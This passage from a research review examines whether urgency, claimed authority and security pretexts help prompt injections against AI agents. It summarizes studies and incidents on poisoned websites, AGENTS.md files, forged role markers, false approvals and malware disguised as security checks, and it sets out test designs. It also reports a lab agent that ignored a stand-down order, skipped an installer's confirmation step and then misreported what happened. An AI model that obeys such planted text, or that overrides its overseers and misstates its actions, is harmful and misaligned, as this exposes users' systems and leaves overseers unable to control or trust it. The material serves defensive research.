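Those small differences don't show that the cues had small effects, because the participants chose when to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that urgency raises the success rate from 8% to 10% on a weak model and from 1% to 2% on a strong one. Participants find the weak model easy, so they make 800 plain attempts and 200 urgent ones on it. They try harder on the strong model, making 200 plain attempts and 800 urgent ones. In total, 66 of the 1,000 plain attempts succeed but only 36 of the 1,000 urgent ones do, so urgency seems to lower the success rate even though it raised it on both models.

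Urgent wording could also seem more effective than it is if people used it mostly on vulnerable models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even a modest difference in which models people used a cue on could hide a real effect or create a false one.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a strategy's success rate may also largely reflect the skill of a few people who favored it. Most attempts combined several strategies, so an urgent message that also posed as the user and planted fake reasoning would count towards the rates for all three.

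The authority category is also too broad to show which cues succeed. It groups messages that claim to come from an administrator with messages that claim to come from the user, and the *AgentDojo* wordings suggest that posing as the user can be unusually effective. Splitting the category would be more informative than collecting many more attempts with the same labels.

Official language appears in some of the most reusable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical texts that succeeded in at least three scenarios. One group consisted of formal documents presented as new operating rules that cancelled the usual ones. Its 11 attacks covered eight scenarios and five models. In a larger group, with 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. In both groups, the attacker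 claims a right to change the agent's rules, which goes further than using an official logo or job title.

### A website that helps first

The clearest sign that deadlines and official branding can matter comes from an attack that starts with useful advice. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 simulated company tasks for coding agents. While searching for guidance, the agent finds a website with five pages of correct advice, and it can check that each piece works. The sixth page presents a harmful action as the next step.

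In one case, the agent is processing a travel reimbursement. The final page tells it to send a letter in the name of the company's finance department to an outside travel company, confirming an advance payment. The page cites an invented rule, offers a faster payment, warns that the advance will otherwise fail, and sets a deadline of 16:00. The agent cannot check the deadline or the warning. It could finish the task safely through the company's own approval process, which pays the next day.

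The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 tasks (85.7%) against Codex running GPT-5.5, 38 (67.9%) against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, and 34 (60.7%) against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus. A task counted as a success if the agent carried out the harmful action within two attempts, which raises the rates above those for a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Codex's rate would correspond to about 62% per attempt.

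Xu and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They also tested the attack without the five helpful pages.

| Version of the attack | Codex (GPT-5.5) | ZCode (GLM-5.3-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| Without the invented rule | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Without the shortcut | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Without the threatened loss | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| Without the deadline | 21.0% | 48.0% |
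| Without the official branding | 29.0% | 43.0% |
| Without the earlier help | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Removing the deadline cut the attacks' success rate by about 65 percentage points on Codex and 20 on ZCode. This is stronger evidence that urgency matters than the small experiments with neutral wording, because the request still came with a reason and the agents were recent. The result for official branding is similar.

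However, these effects can't be added together. On Codex, separately removing the rule, shortcut, threat, deadline and branding caused drops in the success rate that total 321 percentage points, but the complete attack succeeded only 85.7% of the time. Each component seems to have worked only when the others were present. With all five but no earlier help, the attack succeeded in 14 of 56 tasks on Codex, one more than the best of the four older attack methods Xu and colleagues tested for comparison.

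The deadline may have supported the page's argument as well as applying pressure. In the reimbursement case, next-day payment is a good, safe alternative unless the money must arrive today, as the page claims. Without the deadline, there is little reason to choose the faster payment. If the page is then less persuasive, the cause might be the weaker argument rather than the calmer tone. A tester could separate the two effects by keeping the cut-off time but stating it in plain words.

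Xu and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded against all three agents on every task that involved sending an unauthorized statement in the company's name. In the same section, they report that ZCode resisted nearly all of those tasks and that QwenCode resisted them more often than other tasks. These accounts contradict each other, so the breakdown by type of harm is unreliable, but the overall totals don't depend on which one is correct.

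An attacker would still need the agent to find the website. Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of the help pages on public domains and let ZCode search the web normally. It found the intended page in 46 of the 56 tasks and used its advice in 43.

### The same words in a different place

The same wording can give very different results depending on where the agent reads it. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, planted the same text either in a tool's output or in the description of what the tool does. They tested 13 models on the *AgentDojo* tasks. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's request 8.8% of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

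Most models were less extreme. But in 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer when the text was in the output looked like the less safe of the two when it was in the description. A study that put its urgent messages in descriptions and its neutral ones in outputs could therefore find a large effect of urgency in either direction, even if the wording made no difference.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, list nine features that vary between injections, including whether the user can see the instruction, whether it relates to the user's topic, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it lets the agent finish the original task. Another is whether the system trusts the source, which is different from whether the text claims to be official.

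Urgency and claimed authority are not on the list. They may still have an effect, because Chang and colleagues included only features that change which defences can work. But the list helps identify what else might explain a difference in success between two attacks. In *AgentDojo*, for example, the message posing as the user let the agent finish its original task, while the orders to ignore previous instructions did not. In TRAP, the tailored texts were more closely related to what the user had asked for.

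Chang and colleagues also checked nine existing sets of tests and found that 13% of possible category pairs never occurred. Some newer tests do record urgency. *ContextLure* (2026), for instance, grades its planted messages by how urgent and important they claim the action is.

The successful attacks in *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent tests into injection tests, used a variety of pretexts. Some presented false information as a correction to an old record or as a platform requirement. Others posed as the user or described an extra action as a safety measure. The analysis doesn't count how often each approach appeared, so it can't show which worked best.

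### Results for newer models

Many of the models in these studies are now old, but newer models are not always harder to fool. The website that helped first fooled ZCode in 25.0% of tasks with GLM-5.1 and 67.9% with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model checking more before it acted.

The type of attack matters a lot on newer models too. Codex running GPT-5.5 fell for *AgentDojo*-style attacks in 14.3% of the company tasks, compared with 85.7% for the website that helped first. Liang and colleagues tested other recent models on AgentLure, a set of attacks that disguise instructions as information the agent needs for its task. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 33.1% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 22.5% on GPT-5.4 mini and 21.6% on Kimi K2.6.

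*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares social engineering alone with social engineering plus a planted instruction. On one of its measures of vulnerability, adding the instruction raised GPT-6's score from 16.9% to 42.5% and GPT-5.4's from 18.1% to 68.8%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 35.0%, the highest of the three, to 15.6%, the lowest, apparently because the model recognized the instruction as an attack and became more careful.

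## What is special about a message that claims to protect security?

Most planted instructions ask an agent to do something that looks risky, such as sending a file to a stranger. A careful agent can protect its user from these by doing nothing. A security message makes doing nothing look dangerous. In the failing build, the page claims that intruders can already get into the server, so keeping the old library seems reckless and installing the attacker's package seems careful. Scareware offered people the same false choice. An agent that takes security seriously might therefore be easier to fool with this pretext than with any other.

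To test whether a security claim makes a message more persuasive, a tester would keep the package, the deadline and the official source the same and change only the reason. One page could say that the old library lets intruders in, and another that it gets dates wrong in leap years. If agents installed the package more often after reading the first page, the security claim would have an effect beyond urgency and authority. None of the work in this section makes that comparison. A study of an automated software pipeline comes closest, because it compares two wordings of a harmful request. The other tests and incidents show that attacks can succeed with a security pretext or with no pressure at all, but they don't show how much the pretext contributed.

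### How a false claim changes the calculation

In the earlier calculation about deadlines, one message in five was fake, obeying a fake one cost $10,000, and delay cost $500, so checking first was better. A false alarm can make acting immediately seem better by exaggerating the damage from delay.

A false approval instead makes the message seem less likely to be harmful, and it can do so in a calm tone. If the agent believes that a security team has already checked the request, it might lower its estimate of the probability of harm from 20% to 2%. Acting at once then has an expected cost of $200, compared with $490 for checking, so another check looks like a waste of time.

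An attacker can also disguise the harmful program as a security check. An agent trying to act responsibly then runs the attacker's program. The calculation doesn't help here because it is valid only if checking reveals the truth.

This calculation is not unique to security. A fake invoice with a late fee also makes delay look expensive, and a forged signature from the finance director also makes a payment look safe. Security would be special only if agents gave it extra weight, perhaps because their developers trained them to prevent harm. A message about security could also make an agent less likely to comply, since it may remind the agent that attackers exist. In Patel and Pai's experiment, that thought accompanied Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals.

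### A false record of approval

Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, tested a false approval on a chain of five agents that turned outside requests into released software. The first agent sorted the requests, the second wrote the code, the third scanned it for security problems, the fourth reviewed the result, and the fifth approved and released it. Each agent ran on a different model. The scanner was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the reviewer was GPT-4o.

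The attacker could only submit a request. It asked for a feature that would report how people used the software, but the feature would also send the program's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) to an outside address. One version of the request was crude, and the other said the company had already reviewed and approved the change under an internal security procedure, so nobody needed to review it again. Sidot counted a run as compromised if the released code would have sent all the settings to the attacker. The release was simulated, and no real data left the system.

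| Request | Scanner | Compromised runs |
|---|---|---|
| Crude, initial sample | Present | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Crude, enlarged sample | Present | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| With false approval | Present | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| With false approval | Removed | 18 of 40 (45%) |

With the scanner in place, the false approval raised the compromise rate from 5% to 10%, a difference of only two runs. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.68, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −8 to +19 percentage points. In the enlarged sample of crude requests, the difference shrinks to 3.3 points. A tester would need about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 10%.

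The scanner's own decisions are a slightly stronger hint. It blocked 42 of 119 crude requests (35%) but only about 20% of the 40 with the false approval, though that difference could still be chance (p roughly 0.1). Asking the scanner to explain its assessment raised its blocking rate from 20% to 44% when it believed it was the only security check, but made no difference when it believed that others would check too.

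Sidot puts more weight on the approval notes, in which agents mentioned the environment variables and cited the earlier approval as their reason for accepting them. The notes show that the agents used the claim to justify their decisions, but the agents might have decided the same way without it, since the scanner let through about 65% of the crude requests, which had no approval to cite.

The study's headline figure is its worst case, a compromise rate of 55% (11 of 20 runs) when the request claimed approval, the scanner was missing, and each remaining checker believed that others were also checking. Sidot gives no rate for the crude request without a scanner, so we can't tell from the 55% how much the approval claim added. The scanner did help, since removing it while keeping the approval claim raised the compromise rate from 10% to 45%.

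Even a much larger version of this study would not show whether claiming to protect security has a special effect. According to Sidot, the study compares authority-framed wording with crude wording, so more than the approval may have changed. It also doesn't test a request approved by another department, such as finance. All the runs used one scenario and one set of models.

Sidot's company, Senthex, makes the software firewall that recorded the runs. The firewall only observed them, without blocking anything, and its detector for dangerous code flagged none of the 40 requests with the false approval. But the paper recommends a control that tracks where requests come from, and Senthex, which sells protection for agents, has a commercial interest in showing that other safeguards are not enough.

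### False alerts on the screen

Fake alerts aimed at people usually appear on a screen, and some agents also work by looking at a screen. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang added pop-ups to simulated desktop and web tasks. The agents clicked them 86% of the time on average, and their task completion rate fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did little to help.

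Those models are now old, and the high rate is weak evidence that alarm made the agent click. The standard pop-up opened with a short summary of the user's request, so the agent may have clicked because the pop-up looked like part of the task. Relevance to the task and a button to click also helped the attacks in the 2025 TRAP tests, so a security pop-up can work for reasons unrelated to security.

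Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes an attack that presented a risky act as a precaution, using a planted email saying that messages in the inbox had to be deleted for security reasons. Claude deleted them without asking the user, though deleting someone's email would normally call for confirmation. Across 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, the success rate was 23.6% without the new defences and 11.2% with them. These rates are averages over many pretexts, and Anthropic doesn't report a rate for the same email with a different reason for the deletion.

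In 2026, the security firm Tenet showed that false error reports could also trick coding agents. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes the test, which closely resembles the failing build. Tenet planted a false report in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. When a developer asked a coding agent to investigate, the agent read the report's fake "Resolution" section and ran a package that Tenet controlled.

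A team at Mozilla used a false error message to attack Claude Code. According to TechRadar's *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this*, the agent ran a dangerous command as if it were a routine recovery step, which gave the attackers remote control of the developer's machine. The harmful instruction came from outside the project's files, which all looked normal, and arrived while the agent was working.

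Both demonstrations suggest another explanation for why false security warnings succeed. The agent has a problem to solve, and the text offers a solution. A warning about a critical flaw also offers one, in the form of a patch or a replacement. If the offer of a repair is what persuades the agent, the page about leap years should work as well as the page about intruders.

### When the attack poses as a security check

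In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, published "Friendly Fire", an attack on agents that look for security flaws. In the attack, a user asks Claude Code or Codex to test the security of an open-source library. The attacker has added a note to the library's documentation that recommends a security-checking script, and the script starts a malicious program. Other planted files make that program look harmless.

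Both agents ran in modes where an automatic classifier approves commands that appear safe, so the user didn't have to approve anything. Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They report repeating it "numerous times, with success", but give no success rates.

The planted note was short and polite, with no deadline and no claim of official standing or approval. Milanov and Khlaaf avoided an open command because they expected the agents' safeguards to catch one. They mention a cruder case in which the maintainer of another library planted an instruction to delete tests and code, and Claude Code detected it. The contrast fits the idea that harmful acts succeed more easily when they look responsible. But the two cases involved different requests in different projects, so they only illustrate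 the idea.

In some runs, the agents noticed evidence that something was wrong but gave it too little weight and went ahead anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes recognized that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes saw that the program did not match its supposed source code. Sidot's agents similarly approved code after noting that it would send out environment variables.

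Friendly Fire is the clearest example of a malicious program disguised as a precaution, but it doesn't show whether the disguise worked because it invoked security or because it fit the task. The user had asked for a security test, so a security script was what the agent was looking for. If the user had asked for help with the library's speed, a fake speed test might have worked equally well. A fairer test would use a task unrelated to security, such as fixing the build.

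### Calm instructions in trusted places

Attackers have also used text that isn't written to alarm the agent. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. This is a standard name for project instructions, which coding agents read when they start work in a folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it told the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, says its software stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody knew how the file had reached the computer, although the researchers showed that a web page could put one there without the user clicking anything.

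The firm then tested the file on Codex. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. Forever attributed the attack's success to the document's calm, reasonable tone.

That may be right, but the reported tests don't compare the calm file with an urgent one. Codex is designed to follow instructions in files with this name, so an urgent version might have worked just as well. The calm file already succeeded more than 90% of the time, so urgency could have added less than 10 percentage points. The test does show that an attack can succeed almost every time without urgent wording when the text is where the agent expects instructions.

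Forever wrote a different file for Claude Code. According to VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), it asked the agent to send its traffic through a supposedly internal gateway. This is a mild authority cue because it implies that the change is company policy. The traffic actually went to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token. David says that the token leaked in about half of the tests, while VPNLab says that about half led to the researchers' code running on the machine. The lower rate doesn't show that the official pretext was weaker than the calm engineering notes, because the agent and the requested action were also different.

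Similar files have appeared in code repositories. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) mentions a report by the security firm JFrog, from the last week of October, that 42 repositories contained malicious AGENTS.md files. This count shows that attackers are trying the method, but not how often agents obeyed or whether the wording made a difference.

The text doesn't have to come from an attacker. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt on their websites to help AI agents use their products, often with installation instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, from September 2026, reports that researchers at the start-up Pandex examined thousands of these files and found that some named packages that no longer existed or never had. Anyone could register those names and decide what the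 packages contained.

Pandex registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that contacted its server when run. The first contact came within minutes according to Tom's Hardware, and within an hour according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). Tom's Hardware counts 237 faulty references in 8,565 files, while Schneier on Security counts 120 files, each on a different website, out of 8,265.

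These were ordinary installation instructions with no false alarm or invented approval. They had real authority because they were on the companies' own websites, so an agent that checked their publisher would have found a legitimate source. The danger was in the packages, which had changed hands or never had an owner, while the instructions stayed the same. Pandex measured whether machines ran its packages, not how the wording of the instructions affected them.

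### A deployed agent and an ordinary post

An agent can also take an unauthorized action after reading something that nobody meant as an attack. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university laboratory that used six agents for its daily work. The main agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could install software and run almost any command. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

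The head of the laboratory asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, but the reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks or shown that the laboratory needed it. The head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The main agent presented the tool as the answer to a problem with the laboratory's systems. The head replied "continué", meaning the agent should keep talking. The agent took this as approval and started the installation in the same reply.

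When the installer stopped to ask for confirmation, the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This added 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed another package system-wide and tried to run a command as administrator, which the computer blocked. About 12 minutes after the exchange began, the head noticed and told the agent to stop. The reviewing agent removed one package the next day, but a full examination found the rest of the damage only days later.

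The thread contained some familiar cues. It linked the tool to Google, described other users' excitement, and suggested that the technology was moving faster than most people realized. Cuadros and Maiga identified these cues only after the incident, and they note that most technology announcements have similar ones. The thread did not claim to protect security. The only security warning was a genuine one from the reviewing agent, which the main agent overrode.

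This is a single case, and the thread may not have caused the agent's behaviour. The agent was already inclined to install the tool. Its instructions were to ask when uncertain but also to be resourceful before asking, and no software enforced the decision to wait. The logs contain no comparable incident from about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access, but that is a short period for judging how unusual the behaviour was. Cuadros built and ran the system and also took part in the incident. He and Maiga say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the thread's effect.

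The agent's own explanations don't resolve the question either. It first told the reviewing agent that the process failed because a necessary component was missing, as if the blocked administrator command were a technical fault. In a later structured interview, it called the same events a policy violation. It also said the tool's benefits were so great that they "surely" cancelled the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga treat this as a story produced afterwards. The same caution applies to the approval notes in Sidot's pipeline, because an agent can cite a reason that had little influence on what it did.

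## Why would a model without fear or deadlines respond to these cues?

A deadline can rush a busy employee into skipping a check, and refusing an order from the boss can feel risky. An agent has no job to lose and can usually run another search in seconds, but it may still have learned from people's writing the rules of thumb they follow under these pressures. There are other explanations for why urgent or official wording might change an agent's behavior, and they make different predictions.

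### Five explanations

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human text. In that text, people who receive an urgent notice from an official body probably do what it says more often than not. The model may comply with such notices because it is continuing that pattern.

A model may also mistake a web page's text for a message from the operator. The operator's messages take priority over web pages, and operators often write in a formal tone. If a model identifies the source of a text partly by its style, it could give a formal-sounding page some of the operator's authority.

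A security warning is also a report that something is broken. Coding agents get a lot of practice at finding and fixing faults, so they may start trying to fix the problem whether or not the warning sounds urgent.

The model may instead be responding to other changes that come with the cue, rather than to the cue itself. Adding a banner and a deadline also makes a page longer, moves the request, often turns a suggestion into a command, and may tie the request more closely to the task.

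Finally, models may have learned from examples of scams and prompt injections that pressure is a sign of fraud. Pressure would then make them less likely to comply.

| Explanation | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Learned compliance | More official wording has a stronger effect, even when the model correctly represents the text as a web page |
| Mistaken source | The wording works only when it makes the model represent the page as a message from the user or operator |
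| Repair routine | A calm report of an ordinary fault works as well as a security alarm, and neither works when nothing needs fixing |
| Incidental changes | The effect disappears when the neutral version has the same length, layout, commands and relevance to the task |
| Sign of fraud | Urgent wording does worse than neutral wording, especially after training against injections |

Several of these could be true of the same model, and learned compliance and suspicion could cancel out.

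### Text that seems to come from someone else

Models can mistake the source of a text. The role labels on messages reach the model as special markers in the text. Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, planted imitations of these markers in tool outputs, so that part of the output looked like a system message followed by a user's request. They compared this with a plain attack that contained the same emphatic command and request.

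The forged markers raised the average success rate across six open models from 5.2% to 32.1% on *AgentDojo* and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent, another set of injection tests. Emphasis can't explain the gain, because the attack had the same wording with and without the markers. The researchers also replaced characters in the markers with lookalikes. The markers would look almost the same to a person, but the *AgentDojo* success rate on Qwen-3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as the plain attack.

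A forged marker deceives a model much more directly than an official tone does, but style can mislead a model too, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for different roles and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only what the markers changed. They then marked real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

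This confusion predicted which attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues inserted a command into web pages that told the model to steal a file of passwords. They kept the command fixed but framed it in 212 ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They made 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of coming from the user, and 70% in the group where it gave the highest. The relationship held after they adjusted for the role each frame claimed. In their statistical model, a 10-point rise in this probability multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This may help explain why posing as the user worked so well in *AgentDojo*.

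It is less clear that a security notice benefits in the same way. Ye and colleagues did not test urgent or official wording, and a formal bulletin doesn't sound much like a user. A notice on a web page is also unlikely to pass for a system message, at least on gpt-oss-20b, because it arrives after the conversation has started. In that model, the probe rated text at the very start of a conversation as a system message whatever its markers, but gave a genuine system message placed later a score of only about 5%.

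### Believing an official source

An official notice can also work because the model believes it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a short note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of the models, the note changed 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

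Although every note named the same wrong answer, in all five open models a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a note citing a verified source changed the most. A placebo note, which gave a fact in the same format, changed at most 2.9% of answers. Learned compliance predicts this graded effect, which the presence of an extra note can't explain on its own.

Kumar and Chopra then identified the pattern of internal activity that the source note added, and a separate pattern that appeared when a user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. They removed each pattern while the model answered. The table shows how much this reduced agreement with the wrong answer in Qwen3.5-27B.

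| Pattern removed | Answer came from a verified source | Answer came from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source pattern | 69.6 points | 16.8 points |
| User pattern | 10.8 points | 41.6 points |

Two other open models gave similar results. If the note worked because the models mistook it for the user's own opinion, removing the user pattern should have weakened its effect much more than it did. The results therefore favour learned compliance over confusion about the note's source. They don't rule out such confusion, because the pattern for a user who claims expertise may differ from the one that marks text as the user's.

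The study also doesn't show where the models learned to defer. They could have learned this from human text, but developers also train models to rely on search results, which could teach the same thing. The study only tested how models answer questions, so it doesn't show how an agent would act on a false belief.

*Who is In Charge?* (Siqi Zeng, 2025) found a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B. The internal patterns that predicted whether the model would follow a chief executive over an intern, or a scientific journal over a blog, were similar to each other. The pattern for following a system message over a user was different from both. This difference could come from how the prompts were laid out, since the chief executive and the intern always appeared in the same message, while the system and the user had separate ones.

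*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 450 tasks, changing only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. This changed the model's next action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct choice, and in 1.7% where it supported that choice. A model that believed every source equally would also take the same action both times, so the low figures don't mean that the models ignored untrusted statements.

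### A request that fits the task

If a warning works by getting the model to start fixing a problem, its relevance to the task should matter more than its tone. *TopicAttack* (2025) tested relevance by putting an invented conversation before the planted request, which moved gradually from the subject of the retrieved text to the attacker's subject. On the InjecAgent benchmark, this succeeded 78.6% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 50.8% for the request alone.

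The attack differed in two ways besides its gradual change of subject. Its conversation opened with a fake reply suggesting that the model had already finished the user's task, and the attack ended with an order to disregard later instructions. An older attack with a fake reply succeeded 55.7% of the time, so the reply probably explains only a small part of the gain. The closing order mattered more when a defence repeated the user's instruction after the retrieved text. In a question-answering test on Llama-3.1-8B with that defence, removing the order cut the success rate from 72.7% to 46.8%.

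These results suggest that an attack works better when it connects smoothly to the surrounding text, but the planted requests were not repairs. Patel and Pai's error messages come closer, although the position of the instruction may also have affected those results. The page about leap years would be a better test.

*TopicAttack* also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it computes the next word. Attacks succeeded more often when the planted instruction received more attention relative to the user's. High attention doesn't always mean compliance, though, because a model also has to process an instruction to recognize it as an attack. The correlation therefore doesn't show that attention causes attacks to succeed, or that urgent wording works by attracting attention.

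In tests by Chang, Jun and Lee, forged markers raised the planted instruction's share of the attention going to the two instructions by 7 percentage points in Qwen-3 and 19 in gpt-oss-120b. Yet the success rate on InjecAgent rose by 31 points in Qwen-3 and only 14 in gpt-oss-120b. Showing that urgent words attract attention would therefore be weak evidence that they make an agent comply.

### The order of two lines

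Moving an instruction without rewording it can change whether a model follows it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two different formats for the same output. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.

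If the page about the date library also mentions a safe upgrade, and the urgent version moves the demand for the attacker's package above it, the agent might choose the package because it comes first. A tester could easily mistake this for an effect of urgency. The figures come from direct conflicts between short, plain lines, so the effect of order on a real web page could be much smaller.

Still, incidental changes don't explain everything, because the number of wrong answers changed when Kumar and Chopra varied only how the note described its source. The effect of an authoritative style also depends on the model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using such a style in the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with that message by 27 percentage points over a plain style, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A system message has real authority, though, so the style might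 not have the same effect in a web page.

### When pressure raises suspicion

Training against attacks can make a model wary of particular words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding words associated with attacks to harmless requests made some defended models refuse more often. A model that became wary of "urgent" or "mandatory" might ignore true warnings as well as false ones. That might be why GPT-5.4 seems to have dismissed some legitimate emails in *AgentPhishing*.

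There is little evidence about urgency itself. In one experiment, Chang, Jun and Lee planted invented conversations that used different kinds of persuasion. Time pressure generally worked better than negotiation, but they included no neutral conversation for comparison.

Models may learn to comply with urgent notices and to distrust them through the same process. A model would tend to associate such notices with compliance if most of those in its training data were genuine advisories, and with fraud if it had seen thousands of labelled injections. If so, the effect of urgency should shrink or reverse when developers train the same model against injections. Urgent wording could also help an attack in a software advisory but hurt it in an email from a stranger.

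### Why not ask the agent?

An agent that replaced the date library might explain that the page reported a critical flaw. That explanation wouldn't show what caused the replacement, because the agent could give it whether it had deferred to an official source, started a routine repair or followed the first instruction on the page.

The reason given for complying could also have had almost no influence. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded 63% of the time when the argument for complying was plausible, and 60% when it was absurd, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. Rewriting the reasoning in ordinary prose, with the same argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, so the style mattered far more than the argument. In one published example, the model repeated the invented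 argument in its own reasoning before complying, so anyone reading that reasoning would have wrongly blamed the argument.

Models also fail to mention things that did affect them. In Laddha and colleagues' study, the order of two instructions often determined which one the models followed, but a keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged. An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test next, and it may contain warning signs, such as a suspicion the agent raised and then ignored.

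Measurements of internal activity avoid some of these problems, but a pattern can predict behaviour without controlling it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a probe predicted with 97% accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted, compared with 80% for a prediction from basic facts about the prompt. On a smaller set of conflicts, the researchers strengthened the pattern that best separated the two outcomes, but compliance with the system message rose only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Strengthening a different pattern, which separated the outcomes less well, raised compliance to 53.0%.

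The same caution applies to the evidence that agents mistake the source of a command. Ye and colleagues changed the text around the command, which could have affected both the probe's reading and the agent's decision. To show that the confusion itself makes agents comply, researchers would have to change the internal pattern directly without changing the web page.

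## How could a test isolate urgency and authority from everything else?

To find out why an agent replaced the date library, a tester has to change the page one feature at a time and watch what the agent does, because the agent's own explanation can't show the reason.

The two pages from the failing build differ in too many ways to isolate urgency and authority. The urgent, official page combines a deadline, the name of a response team, a claim of approval and a warning about customer data. If agents installed the attacker's package more often after reading it, any of these could be the reason. The warning also adds information that the neutral page lacks and that a calm reader might reasonably act on.

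### Crossing the cues with the truth

A better test adds or removes two cues on the page separately. The urgency cue is the deadline and a sentence saying that delay will cause harm. The authority cue is the response team's name and a sentence presenting the team as the issuer. Every version, including the neutral one, now says that customer data is at risk. No version says that anyone has approved the replacement, because a claim of permission may work for different reasons than an official tone and needs its own test.

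Including or leaving out each cue gives four versions of the page: neutral, only urgent, only official, and both. Statisticians call this a factorial design. It shows what each cue does alone and whether the two strengthen or weaken each other.

The test also needs genuine advisories, so that an agent can't pass by ignoring every page. It is cleaner to keep the page the same and change the records the agent can consult, because separately written true and false pages would differ in many small ways. In the genuine version, the advisory database lists the flaw, and the library's own website names the new package as its successor. In the false version, the database has no such entry, and the package registry shows that a stranger uploaded the package two days ago. The package is harmless in both versions and only logs each installation. An agent that never looks at the records sees the same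 text either way, so it should install the package equally often in both versions.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks on a similar principle. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single element of the request, the environment or the tools, and the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and choosing at random gets at most 25% right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right.

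Varying urgency, authority and the truth of the claim independently makes eight combinations. A non-security version of each brings the total to 16. In that version, the old library gets dates wrong in leap years and will corrupt customers' invoices, and the project's list of known bugs either confirms this or doesn't. The package, the deadline and the named issuer stay the same, but the issuer is described as a response team for software faults. The tester should make the stated losses as similar as possible, although a corrupted invoice and a stolen password will never be exactly equal.

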